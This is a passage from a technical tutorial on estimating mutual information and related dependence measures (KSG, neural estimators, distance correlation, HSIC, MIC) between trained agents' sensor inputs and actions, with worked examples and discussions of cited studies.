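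The number of parts in the decomposition also grows quickly, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) applied an extension of the decomposition, which covers a system's information about its own future, to layers of 64 hidden units in trained agents. To make the calculation feasible, they split the units into two groups and averaged the activity within each, so they could not detect any synergy inside a group.

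### Scale, sign and direction

Mutual information does not change when an analyst re-encodes a variable without merging any of its values, for example by converting degrees to radians, cubing a sensor reading or renumbering the actions. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (Candadai, 2021) describes it as a kind of generalized correlation and counts this insensitivity to scale as an advantage when comparing different systems. For policies it is also a drawback, because mutual information does not reflect the size of an effect. The policies u = x and u = 5 + 0.001 · x both have 2 bits of mutual information with the sensor of the two-mode policy, although the second policy's actions hardly vary.

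Mutual information also does not capture the sign of a relation. The action rises with the sensor in mode 1 and falls with it in mode −1, but the mutual information is 2 bits in both. Timme and Lapish note that one cannot tell from a value of 0.05 bits whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Finding out which way the agent steers when a reading rises requires looking at the response itself.

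Mutual information is also symmetric, since I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so it doesn't show which variable affects the other. An agent's observation affects its action, and its action affects the next observation, so either effect can produce high mutual information between the two series. Recording which came first helps, but it doesn't show that the policy uses an input, because a copy of the sensor that the policy ignores also comes before the action.

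### Comparing bits with correlations

There is one case with a simple exchange rate between the two measures. If X and Y are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

I(X;Y) = −½ · log₂(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 bits of mutual information, and a correlation of 0.9 to 1.20 bits. The mutual information grows without limit as the correlation ρ approaches 1.

Pigozzi and Levin applied this formula to hidden units after transforming each variable to make its own distribution normal, but 28.53% of the units still failed a test of normality. The larger problem would remain even if all of them had passed, because two variables can each be normal without being jointly normal. The formula depends only on ρ, so it misses any dependence that ρ misses. Suppose the sensor of the two-mode policy is normally distributed around 0 and the mode is still random. The action is then normally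 distributed too, and its correlation with the sensor is 0, so the formula gives 0 bits even though the sensor fixes the size of every action.

Run backwards, the formula turns bits into a number between 0 and 1:

√(1 − 2^(−2I))

This is 0.87 for the sensor and the action of the two-mode policy. Other common normalisations divide the mutual information by an entropy. The ratio I(X;Y)/H(Y) is the share of the uncertainty about Y that X removes. It is 1/2 for the sensor, 0 for the mode and 1 for both together. Symmetric versions divide by the average of H(X) and H(Y), or by the square root of their product.

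The choice of divisor matters when the two entropies are very different. The emergency brake of the previous section engages on the top 1% of sensor readings, so its action has an entropy of only 0.081 bits. The sensor reading fully determines the action, so the mutual information is also 0.081 bits, which looks negligible, as the correlation did. Dividing by the entropy of the action gives 1. If the analyst records the sensor in 100 equally full bins, dividing by the average of the two entropies gives 0.02, and dividing by the square root of their product gives 0.11. A normalised value means little unless the paper states which divisor it uses.

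Entropy-based normalisations also need discrete variables. As Timme and Lapish note, the continuous counterpart of entropy can be negative, which makes it useless as a denominator.

### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy leaves no uncertainty about the action once its whole input is known. With discrete actions, the mutual information between state and action is then simply the entropy of the action:

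I(state;action) = H(action) − 0

Here "state" has to mean everything the network uses, including any memory. The two-mode policy fits the rule, since I(x,s;u) and H(u) are both 2 bits.

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, measured how much reward their trained agents earned per bit. They ran deterministic versions of the agents for 50 episodes, sorted the actions into bins and calculated the entropy of the bin counts. For a deterministic agent, this entropy equals the mutual information between states and binned actions. For the stochastic versions, they also sampled 1,000 actions at every state to estimate the uncertainty that remained once the state was known.

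The shortcut doesn't use the inputs, so it takes little compute but can't show which of them matter. A robot that steers by its camera and one that steers by an internal clock would get the same value if their action frequencies were the same.

With continuous actions, mutual information can be infinite, which is why Saanum and colleagues needed bins. One example is the policy u = x, with x distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If the range of each variable is divided into m equal bins, the bin of x determines the bin of u, so the binned mutual information is log₂ m. This is 2 bits with 4 bins and 10 bits with 1,024 bins, and it grows without limit as m increases. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that the mutual information of continuous variables is the upper limit of the binned values over all possible binnings, so it is infinite for this policy.

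The same goes for most deterministic networks with continuous inputs. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, lists tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU among the activation functions that make the mutual information between a network's input and a layer infinite. One exception is a bang-bang controller with two outputs, which can't share more than 1 bit with its input, however finely the sensor measures. Ordinary ReLU units output 0 for a whole range of inputs, and *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that for any ReLU network, infinitely many continuous input distributions give finite mutual information.

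When the true mutual information is infinite, the binned estimate is determined by the analyst's choice of bins. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) gives an upper bound of d · log₂ m bits for d units with m bins each. One action in 4 bins therefore has at most 2 bits of mutual information with any other variable, and one action in 100 bins has at most 6.64 bits. If the bins are so wide that nearly all the data falls into one of them, the estimate is close to 0.

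Binned estimates of mutual information have misled researchers. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) discusses earlier studies that plotted binned mutual information between a network's input and its layers. For deterministic networks with tanh or sigmoid units, the true mutual information is infinite if the inputs are continuous and constant if they are discrete. A rise or fall in the binned value therefore reflects a change in how the activations fall into the bins, not a change in the mutual information.

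Noise in the output also makes the mutual information finite. If u = x + noise, where x and the noise are both normal and the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of x, the mutual information is 3.33 bits. If the noise has a hundredth of the standard deviation of x, it is 6.64 bits. In a stochastic policy the noise is part of the policy, so the value describes the agent. But two agents with the same average response to a sensor can still differ by several bits because one explores more than the other. If the analyst adds the noise afterwards, its size is as arbitrary as the width of a bin.

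### Information from one layer to the next

Processing can't create information about the input. If X affects Y only through Z, then

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

In a network without shortcuts between layers, each layer receives its input only from the one before, so by the data processing inequality, information about the observation cannot increase from one layer to the next.

In the two-mode policy, the information about the input shrinks twice. The eight equally likely inputs have an entropy of 3 bits. The hidden layer keeps 2.75 bits, because two of the inputs (x = −3 in mode 1 and x = 3 in mode −1) leave both hidden units at 0. The action keeps 2 bits.

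| Information about | In the inputs | In the hidden layer | In the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and mode together | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |
| Mode alone | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the second row, the hidden layer contains three quarters of the information about the mode, but the action on its own contains none. Finding traces of an input in a hidden layer therefore does not establish that the action varies with that input in the record.

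The inequality applies to whole layers, not to parts of them. Unit h₁ alone has 1.55 bits of information about the two inputs, while the action has 2 bits because it also depends on h₂. Similarly, the action of an agent with memory can carry more information about the world than the current observation does, because the action can also depend on earlier observations.

### A policy with the maximum value and no use

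High mutual information between state and action means that the policy responds to its input, but the response may have no benefit. Bakker, van Hoof and Welling (2020) give an example in *Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search*. An MRI scanner measures an image as a set of spatial frequencies, usually one column at a time, and measuring fewer columns shortens the scan. Bakker et al. trained policies to choose the next column to measure based on the image reconstructed so far. They calculated the mutual information between the reconstruction and the chosen column to find out how much each policy adapted to individual images.

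They then described a policy that would reach the maximum mutual information whether or not its choices were useful. The policy assigns each of 128 images a different one of 128 columns, with certainty. Over all the images, every column is equally likely, so the entropy of the choice is ln 128. For any given image, the entropy is zero. The mutual information is therefore ln 128, which is about 4.85 nats or exactly 7 bits. Shuffling the assignments would give the same value, even if the new columns were less useful for their images.

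Bakker and colleagues' results for knee scans show the opposite case. They scored the final images by structural similarity, which measures how closely a reconstruction matches the full image and equals 1 for a perfect match. On the longer of their two tasks, choosing columns at random scored 0.660. A fixed sequence of columns scored 0.742, although its mutual information with the image is 0 at every step because it is the same for every image. Their adaptive "greedy" policy, trained to choose the column with the largest immediate improvement, scored 0.744. The fixed sequence had an unfair advantage because it was the one that worked best on the test images. Even so, most of the improvement over random choice did not require adaptation.

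Bakker and colleagues argue that mutual information is still informative about their policies, because training rewarded the policies only for better images and so did not encourage useless adaptation. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the training worked. On the shorter knee task, a policy trained for the total improvement over the whole scan had higher mutual information in the last few steps than the greedy policy, but its final images scored slightly lower, at 0.7223 against 0.7230.

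## Estimating mutual information from recorded behaviour

The values in the previous section came from known probabilities. A rollout is only a finite list of rows, so the analyst needs an estimator, a procedure that calculates an approximate value from a sample. Estimates vary from one rollout to the next, and they can also be biased, meaning too high or too low on average. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, note that bias is usually the more serious problem for mutual information. Averaging over many rollouts reduces the variation but not the bias.

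### Counting and binning

When both variables are discrete, the analyst can simply count. Let n(a, b) be the number of rows with X = a and Y = b, let n(a) and n(b) be the totals for each value alone, and let N be the number of rows. Replacing every probability with its observed frequency gives

Î(X;Y) = Σ [n(a, b)/N] · log₂[N · n(a, b) / (n(a) · n(b))]

For a continuous variable, the analyst first divides its range into bins and then counts the rows in each.

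Even when X and Y are independent, the counts hardly ever match the products exactly, and any mismatch makes the estimate positive. The size of this effect follows from a classical test of independence. Its G statistic equals 2N · ln 2 · Î, and for independent variables and independent rows it averages about (K_x − 1)(K_y − 1), where K_x and K_y are the numbers of bins. The estimate is therefore too high by about

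(K_x − 1)(K_y − 1) / (2N · ln 2) bits

With 10 bins for each variable, the upward bias in the estimate is 0.117 bits for 500 rows and 0.0012 bits for 50,000. An estimate of 0.1 bits between a sensor and an action in the 500-row record would therefore not be evidence of dependence.

The formula for the bias holds only if there are several rows for each combination of bins. With 100 bins per variable and 500 rows, it gives 14 bits, but the mutual information can't exceed 6.64 bits with 100 bins. The actual estimate for independent variables would be about 4 bits. Conditioning on a third variable multiplies the bias by that variable's number of bins. This matters for inputs like the mode of the two-mode policy, which only conditional mutual information can detect.

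Strong dependence can reverse the sign of the bias. The general formula replaces (K_x − 1)(K_y − 1) with K_xy − K_x − K_y + 1, where K_xy is the number of input-action combinations that can occur. The two-mode policy has eight possible joint values of its two inputs, four actions and eight such combinations, so this expression equals −3. With 100 rows, the estimate for both inputs together would be about 0.02 bits too low.

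Wider bins reduce the bias but hide detail in the relation. *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) measured this trade-off on simulated data with a three-valued discrete variable and a continuous one. The estimate equals the entropy of the discrete variable when each bin holds a single point, however weak the relation, and is 0 when one bin holds every point. The best bin size is between these extremes and depends on the shape of the data, which someone analysing a trained agent doesn't know in advance. For 10,000 points, it was about 100 points per bin when the continuous variable followed a square wave and about 600 when it followed a bell curve.

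### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's *Estimating Mutual Information* avoids bins by using the distances between rows. Its first algorithm, often called KSG, works as follows for an input x and a continuous action u.

1. Rescale both variables to the same variance, and define the distance between two rows as the larger of their difference in x and their difference in u.
2. For each row, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small whole number.
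3. Count the other rows whose x is closer than this distance (n_x) and those whose u is closer (n_u).
4. Average over all rows and calculate

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_u + 1)]

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats. If x and u are independent, many rows are close in x but far apart in u, so the counts are large and the estimate is near 0. If they are strongly dependent, rows that are close in x are also close in u, so the counts stay small and the estimate is larger.

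The neighbourhoods shrink where rows are dense. Using one distance for all the counts also lets errors from uneven density partly cancel. In simulations, Kraskov and colleagues found no bias for independent variables, though they could not prove that there is none. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. Convergence can be slow in many dimensions. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, cite a bound on the bias that falls roughly as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of both variables together. If the bias fell at that rate, halving it would take 4 times as many rows for one sensor and one action (d = 2), but 1,024 times as many for d = 10.

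The algorithm fails when values repeat. In a record of 1,000 rows from the two-mode policy, each combination of sensor and action occurs about 125 times, so the distance to the third neighbour is 0 for every row. No row can be closer than 0, so both counts are 0 and the formula gives 13 bits when the true value is 1. Kraskov and colleagues recommend adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰ to break the ties. Mesner and Shalizi's estimator instead replaces k with the number of rows at or within the chosen distance (here 125) and includes the tied rows in the other two counts (here 250 each). The result is close to ln(125 · 1,000 / 250²) = ln 2, which is 1 bit.

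Their method also estimates conditional mutual information and accepts any mixture of discrete and continuous variables. But they prove that the estimate tends to 0 as the number of conditioning variables grows, so an analyst who conditions on fifty other sensors may get a value near 0 even for an input that matters.

Nearly deterministic relations cause a different failure. For the policy u = x with a continuous sensor, the true mutual information is infinite, but the KSG formula reduces to ψ(N) − ψ(k), which depends only on the number of rows N and the neighbour count k. With k = 3, it gives 8.63 bits for 1,000 rows and 15.28 bits for 100,000.

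A little noise makes the true value finite but does not solve the problem. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, tested the estimator on normally distributed inputs, with slightly noisy copies as outputs. In one setting, with 8,000 samples and k = 5, the true value was 9.64 bits and the estimator could return at most 10.50 bits. It still underestimated the true value by 0.41 bits for one-dimensional variables, 1.05 bits for two dimensions and 2.40 bits for four. Gorle and Weissman also proved that if the information grows with the logarithm of the sample size, the scatter in the estimates disappears but a fixed error can remain, so repeated estimates can agree closely and still be wrong.

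Many agents choose from a short list of actions while their sensors are continuous. Ross adapted the nearest-neighbour method to this case. For each row, the algorithm finds the k-th nearest neighbour in x among the N_a rows with the same action, and then counts all rows within that distance, whatever their action. If m is this count, including the k-th neighbour itself, the row contributes

ψ(N) − ψ(N_a) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

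and the estimate is the average over all rows. Suppose an agent steers left in 500 of 1,000 rows, and k = 3. If the three nearest rows to a left-steering row all have the same action, m is 3 and the row contributes 1 bit. If every second row nearby has the other action, m is about 6 and the row contributes −0.13 bits. Since the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the action, the infinite values of the continuous case do not arise. In Ross's comparison, no single bin size beat this method on both the square-wave and the bell-shaped data.

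### Neural estimators

Distances between camera images say little about what the images show, and calculating them is slow. Neural estimators instead train a second network, the critic, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The critic T takes an input and an action and outputs a score. For any critic,

I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T] nats

where the first average runs over pairs from the same row and the second over pairs from different rows. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)), apart from an added constant. For the sensor and action of the two-mode policy, half of the shuffled pairs could also occur as real pairs. A critic that scores possible pairs 1 and impossible pairs −1 gives a bound of 0.82 bits, and better training would bring it up to the true value of 1 bit.

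Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) maximizes this bound. *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) describes the algorithm, which draws a small batch of real pairs, forms shuffled pairs by taking the second variable from other rows, adjusts the critic's weights to raise the bound, and repeats until the bound stops rising. Pacelli and Majumdar used it while training robot policies, to limit how much information about the state reaches the variables that determine the action.

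MINE is unstable because a few pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of e^T. If a batch contains none of these pairs, the second term is too small and the estimate too high, so the "lower bound" from a finite sample can exceed the true value. A variant, SMILE, limits the scores to a fixed range, which reduces the scatter, but in tests by Abdelaleem and colleagues it still overestimated high mutual information. A critic can also memorize which input went with which action in a short record, so the analyst should calculate the final estimate on episodes that the critic has not seen.

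InfoNCE is more stable. It takes a batch of K real pairs and scores each input against all K actions in the batch:

I(X;Y) ≥ average of ln[ e^T(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) · Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ]

The sum in the denominator includes the real pair, so the fraction can't exceed K, and the estimate can't exceed ln K nats. With a batch of 128, the limit is 7 bits, and Abdelaleem and colleagues saw the estimates level off there while the true value kept rising. The limit hardly matters for a single discrete action, because an action chosen from 18 options can share at most 4.17 bits of mutual information with any other variable. It can matter a great deal for continuous actions or whole hidden layers.

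For discrete actions there is also a simpler method that needs no shuffled pairs. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes it for the information between an action and the state that follows, but it works equally well for an input. The analyst trains a network q to predict the action from the input x and uses

I(x;action) ≥ H(action) + average of log₂ q(action | x)

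For the two-mode policy, the best predictor from the sensor gives each of two actions probability 1/2, so the bound is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The best predictor from the mode gives each of the four actions probability 1/4, so the bound is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If x is the whole observation of a stochastic policy without memory, the policy network already outputs the correct probabilities, so no predictor needs to be trained.

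### Tests with known answers

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators on data with known mutual information and finds that none is best in every case. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than MINE and InfoNCE, particularly when the mutual information was high, and needed less computation. MINE and InfoNCE, both neural methods, worked with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but failed when it was high. The average error of one InfoNCE network fell by about two thirds between 100 and 2,000 samples, then hardly changed up to 10,000. Estimators based on diffusion models worked best when the mutual information was high, but needed the most data.

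The benchmark results favour k = 1 for KSG, probably because many of the benchmark's true values are high, while Kraskov and colleagues suggest 2 to 4. Going from k = 1 to k = 20 lowers the highest value the estimator can return by 3.75 bits, which matters little for an agent with two actions. For a pure test of independence, Kraskov and colleagues advise a very large k, even up to half the sample size, because bias is not a concern in that case and a large k minimises the scatter.

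Foresti and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour methods needed too much computation on raw pixels, but KSG worked very well on features that a trained network had extracted from small photographs. The same approach could work for an agent that sees pixels, but the estimate would apply to the extracted features, which may contain less information than the images.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested a modified version of InfoNCE on normally distributed data, handwritten digits and film reviews. With a batch of 64, ordinary InfoNCE can't exceed 6 bits, but the modified version stayed closest to the true values, which went up to 10 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues focused on detecting unreliable estimates, by repeating each estimate on smaller parts of the data and checking whether it drifts with sample size. They got reliable estimates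 for 500-dimensional variables from as few as 256 samples, provided that only a few underlying factors linked the variables.

### The Gaussian shortcut and a CartPole network

The quickest estimator assumes that the variables are jointly normal. The analyst fits a linear regression and substitutes its R², the share of variance explained, for ρ² in the previous section's formula, −½ · log₂(1 − ρ²). This needs few rows and no settings, but it misses any dependence that a straight line doesn't capture. It can be inaccurate even when the relationship is monotone. When Abdelaleem and colleagues cubed one of two jointly normal variables, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, this estimate failed while the neural ones stayed close to the true value.

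In an appendix to *A Viscosity Semigroup Framework for Stable Image Reconstruction*, a thesis on medical imaging, Oberoi (2026) used the shortcut on a neural policy trained on CartPole, a task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. She ran the trained policy for 50 episodes, always taking the most probable action, and recorded about 5,500 time steps. To estimate information about the input, she calculated R² between each unit and the main components of the state, applied the Gaussian formula, and averaged over the units in each layer. To estimate information about the action, she sorted each unit's activations into bins with equal numbers of rows, estimated the information from the counts, and again averaged over each layer.

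Both curves fell, rose, fell again and then rose sharply at the output. Curves of exact mutual information could not have this shape. The input curve could never rise, by the data processing inequality. The action curve would be flat at the action's entropy (at most 1 bit), because each whole layer of a deterministic policy determines the action. Oberoi acknowledges that true information cannot rise and attributes the increases to the estimators, which can detect the information more easily in the form that later layers give it.

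Part of the explanation may be simpler. The thesis averages over single units, and such an average can rise even if every value is exact. The two-mode policy shows this for information about the action:

| Layer | Average over single variables, in bits | Whole layer, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (sensor and mode) | 0.50 | 2 |
| Hidden units | 0.80 | 2 |
| Action | 2 | 2 |

A perfect estimator applied to single units would still produce a rising curve.

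The dips in linear R² probably come from the network's activation functions. The thesis labels the five stages net.0 to net.4 and describes the network as having two layers. In the PyTorch programming library, stages with such labels usually alternate between weighted sums and activation functions. If they do here, both dips fall at activation functions and both rises at the weighted sums that follow. Linear R² would tend to fall when an activation function transforms each unit's response non-linearly, and rise when the next layer combines many of these responses. Oberoi interprets the dips as the network discarding irrelevant information, but the curves do not support that interpretation over this simpler one.

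### Consecutive rows are not independent

Most of these methods assume that the rows are independent samples. Rows from a rollout aren't independent, because a cart's position, for example, barely changes from one step to the next. A long record can therefore contain much less evidence than the same number of independent samples would.

Suppose an input and an action are independent of each other, but each has a correlation of 0.95 with its own value one step earlier, and this correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. The variance of the sample correlation between them is then larger than for independent rows by the factor

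(1 + 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 19.5

so 5,500 rows provide about as much evidence as 282 independent ones. With 0.99 in place of 0.95, they are worth only about 55. The bias of the estimates grows in a similar way. Nearest-neighbour methods have an additional problem, because a row's closest neighbours may be the steps just before and after it, which are close in both variables even if the two are unrelated. One remedy is to leave out of the search and the counts all rows within a certain number of steps.

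Significance tests suffer most. The usual permutation test shuffles the actions among the rows, recalculates the estimate and repeats this many times. The shuffled values form the null distribution, the range of estimates to expect without any dependence. If M is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled estimates at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M)

Shuffling single rows destroys the similarity between consecutive actions. The null distribution is then too narrow, and chance agreement between two slowly changing series looks significant. In the example where consecutive values have a correlation of 0.95, a test of linear correlation with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 66%. The Gaussian estimate of mutual information has the same error rate because it depends only on the size of the linear correlation between input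 and output.

A valid null distribution has to break the link between input and action while keeping each series intact. There are several ways to do this:

- Shift the whole action series by a random number of steps relative to the inputs, moving the end of the series to the beginning. The shift must be longer than the time over which the two series remain related.
- Cut the action series into blocks and shuffle the blocks. A record of 5,500 steps gives 55 blocks of 100. Each block should be several times longer than the time over which an action resembles earlier ones.
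- Pair the inputs of one episode with the actions of another, cutting both to the length of the shorter one. With a fixed policy and separately drawn starting states, the episodes are independent.

Swapping episodes is usually the safest option because it leaves no joins within a series. It also preserves whatever the episodes have in common at the same time step. If every episode begins with a swing-up and ends with balancing, inputs and actions from different episodes will still be related through their shared timing, so the test will detect only dependence beyond it. Shifting a single series would destroy the shared timing, and dependence due only to timing could then look like a direct relation.

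None of these methods corrects for a policy that changes during the recording. Such changes caused the false alarms that Papadopoulos and Psannis found. Recording the policy after training has stopped avoids this problem.

Conditional mutual information is harder to test. To test whether the mode matters once the sensor is known, the analyst has to shuffle the mode only among rows with similar sensor readings, which again scrambles the order in time. The practical solution is to thin the record first, keeping only rows far enough apart to be nearly independent. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) applied the estimators of Kraskov and Ross to trained agents, using time steps sampled at random from a batch of trajectories. This has a similar effect if the sample is small compared with the batch.

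### A working procedure

The types of the variables largely determine the estimator.

| Input | Action | Estimator | Setting to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Discrete | Counting, with the bias subtracted | Grouping of rare values |
| Continuous | Discrete | Ross | k |
| Continuous | Continuous, with noise | Kraskov and colleagues | k |
| Continuous | Continuous, deterministic | Binning at a stated resolution | Number of bins |
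| Mixed, or with a few conditioning variables | Any | Mesner and Shalizi | k |
| Images or whole layers | Discrete | Trained predictor of the action | Network size and random seed |

With 10 by 10 bins, keeping the bias below 0.01 bits takes about 5,800 independent rows, or about 114,000 recorded steps if consecutive rows are as strongly related as in the example above. Nearest-neighbour methods have no such simple formula, but the number of independent rows should be well above 2^I, where I is the expected information in bits.

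The null distribution should come from swapped episodes if there are enough, and otherwise from long blocks or shifts. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 alternative arrangements. Testing 400 hidden units at that level would produce about 20 false alarms even if no unit were related to the action. Dividing the threshold by 400 prevents this but requires at least 7,999 arrangements per unit. The average of the null distribution also estimates the bias. Subtracting it works well when dependence is weak but can overcorrect when dependence is strong.

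To check the result, the analyst can repeat the estimate with half and a quarter of the episodes, and with other values of the setting in the table. If the estimate keeps rising as episodes are added, the true value may be infinite or too high to estimate from the sample. The analyst can also test the whole procedure on a case with a known answer by keeping the recorded sensor readings and replacing the actions with an artificial rule, such as pushing left when the reading is below its median and right otherwise. The mutual information under this rule is exactly 1 bit, so a procedure that returns 0.6 or 1.5 bits needs fixing before the analyst applies it to the agent's own actions.

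## Distance, kernel, grid and rank measures of dependence

Mutual information takes many rows to estimate, and for a deterministic policy with continuous actions its true value can be infinite. Distance correlation, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, the maximal information coefficient and Chatterjee's coefficient are common alternatives that stay finite in such cases and reach 0 only when two variables are independent. All four detect that the action of the two-mode policy, u = s · x, depends on the sensor x, although the correlation between x and u is 0. None can detect an effect of the mode s when s is tested alone, because s and u are independent.

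### Distance correlation

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, compare the distances between rows in one variable with the distances between the same rows in the other. The calculation has four steps:

1. For every pair of rows i and j, find the distance between the two sensor readings.
2. Centre the resulting matrix: from each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole matrix. Call the result A.
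3. Do the same for the actions to get B.
4. Average the products A_ij · B_ij over all pairs. This gives the squared distance covariance, dCov²(x,u).

Distance correlation then follows from

dCor² = dCov²(x,u) / √(dCov²(x,x) · dCov²(u,u))

For the sensor of the two-mode policy, the centred distances are:

| Reading | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
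| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

The squares of these entries average 3.25, and the action has the same matrix because it takes the same four values equally often. The sensor fixes only the size of the action, so the average product of the two matrices' entries depends only on each matrix's average over the signs. That average is −0.5 for two rows of equal size and 0.5 for two rows of different size, in both matrices. The products therefore average 0.25, which gives dCor² = 0.25/3.25 = 1/13 and dCor ≈ 0.28. Some papers, including *A new coefficient of correlation* (Chatterjee, 2019), leave out the square root, which would give 0.08 here.

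Distance correlation is 0 only when the variables are independent, provided they have finite averages. A sample value of 1 means that the action is a copy of the input, apart from shifting, uniform rescaling, rotation or reflection, so an input can determine the action and still score below 1. The input can be a vector, but entering sensor and mode together gives only 0.45, even though they determine the action. The score also depends on units, and writing the mode as −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1 raises it to 0.48. Székely and colleagues offer a version that removes this dependence by first rescaling the variables by their covariances.

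Distance correlation can be generalized by raising each distance to a power between 0 and 2. With a power of exactly 2 and single variables, the measure equals the absolute Pearson correlation, which would be 0 for the sensor. Distance correlation also equals the absolute Pearson correlation when both variables have only two values, so it adds no information beyond Pearson correlation for an on/off sensor and an agent with two actions. If an agent has several unordered actions, the analyst can give each one its own 0/1 column, which makes all pairs of different actions equally distant.

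The measure is positive in a finite record even when the variables are independent. If the variables had the distributions of the two-mode policy but were independent, it would typically be around 0.14 with 100 independent rows. The calculation compares every row with every other, so 10,000 rows require 100 million distances per variable, although faster algorithms exist when each of the two variables is a single number.

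### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel assigns a similarity to each pair of values. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²)

where the width σ sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. If K is the matrix of similarities between sensor readings and L the one for actions, the estimator is

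HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

Multiplying by H subtracts averages, and tr sums the diagonal. The formula amounts to centring both matrices as in distance correlation, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, explain HSIC as the size of the covariance between non-linear features of the two variables. The kernel determines those features, so the analyst does not have to list them.

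With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is 0 only under independence. It has no fixed maximum, but dividing by √(HSIC(x,x) · HSIC(u,u)) gives a scaled version that can't exceed 1. For the sensor and action of the two-mode policy, both versions depend heavily on the width:

| Width σ | HSIC | Scaled HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.0000012 | 0.0006 |

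When the kernel is very wide, HSIC behaves like the square of the linear covariance, which is 0 here. When the kernel is very narrow and the data are continuous, each row is similar only to itself, and the scaled value approaches 1 even for unrelated variables. Many researchers set σ to the median distance between rows, which is 2 in this example.

Distance covariance is a special case of HSIC. Take the kernel

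k(x, x′) = |x| + |x′| − |x − x′|

Centring removes the terms |x| and |x′|, because each depends on only one of the two rows. That leaves the centred distance with a minus sign, and the two minus signs cancel when K and L are multiplied. HSIC with this kernel is therefore the squared distance covariance, except that it divides by (n − 1)² instead of n². Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues (2012), in *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels*, proved a general form of this equivalence and found that other kernels in the same family can give more powerful tests than the usual distance.

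HSIC can handle different types of data because the kernel can be chosen to suit them. For unordered actions, an identity kernel can assign 1 to two equal actions and 0 to two different ones. With this kernel on both variables, HSIC is 1/16 for the sensor of the two-mode policy, and the scaled value is 1/3. HSIC also works on vectors, given a kernel that accepts them. The amount of computation again grows with the square of the number of rows.

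### The maximal information coefficient

David Reshef and colleagues proposed the maximal information coefficient (MIC) in 2011. It lays a grid over the scatter plot of two variables, calculates the mutual information between column and row, and divides by the logarithm of the number of columns or rows, whichever is smaller:

MIC = largest value of I(column;row) / log₂(min(columns, rows))

The search covers grids of different sizes and boundaries, but only those with fewer than n^0.6 cells. Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, point out that without a limit, one could split the readings evenly between two columns, give every action its own row, and get a MIC of 1 for any data without repeated values.

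For the two-mode policy, a grid with one column per reading and one row per action has 1 bit of mutual information, which gives 0.5 when divided by log₂ 4. Merging −1 and 1 into a single column and a single row gives a higher score. The row then has an entropy of 1.5 bits, of which 0.5 bits remain once the column is known. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the divisor falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, so MIC ≈ 0.63. This grid has nine cells, so the search can include it only if the record has at least 39 rows of data.

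As the sample grows, MIC tends to 0 for independent variables and to 1 for a large class of noiseless functions. But MIC can also be 1 when the relation is noisy. Chatterjee drew 200 points from two round clusters centred at (0, 0) and (5, 5). Within each cluster, x gave no information about y, yet MIC was 1.00. An agent that behaves differently in two regimes could easily produce data like this, and MIC would not reflect any of the variation within each regime.

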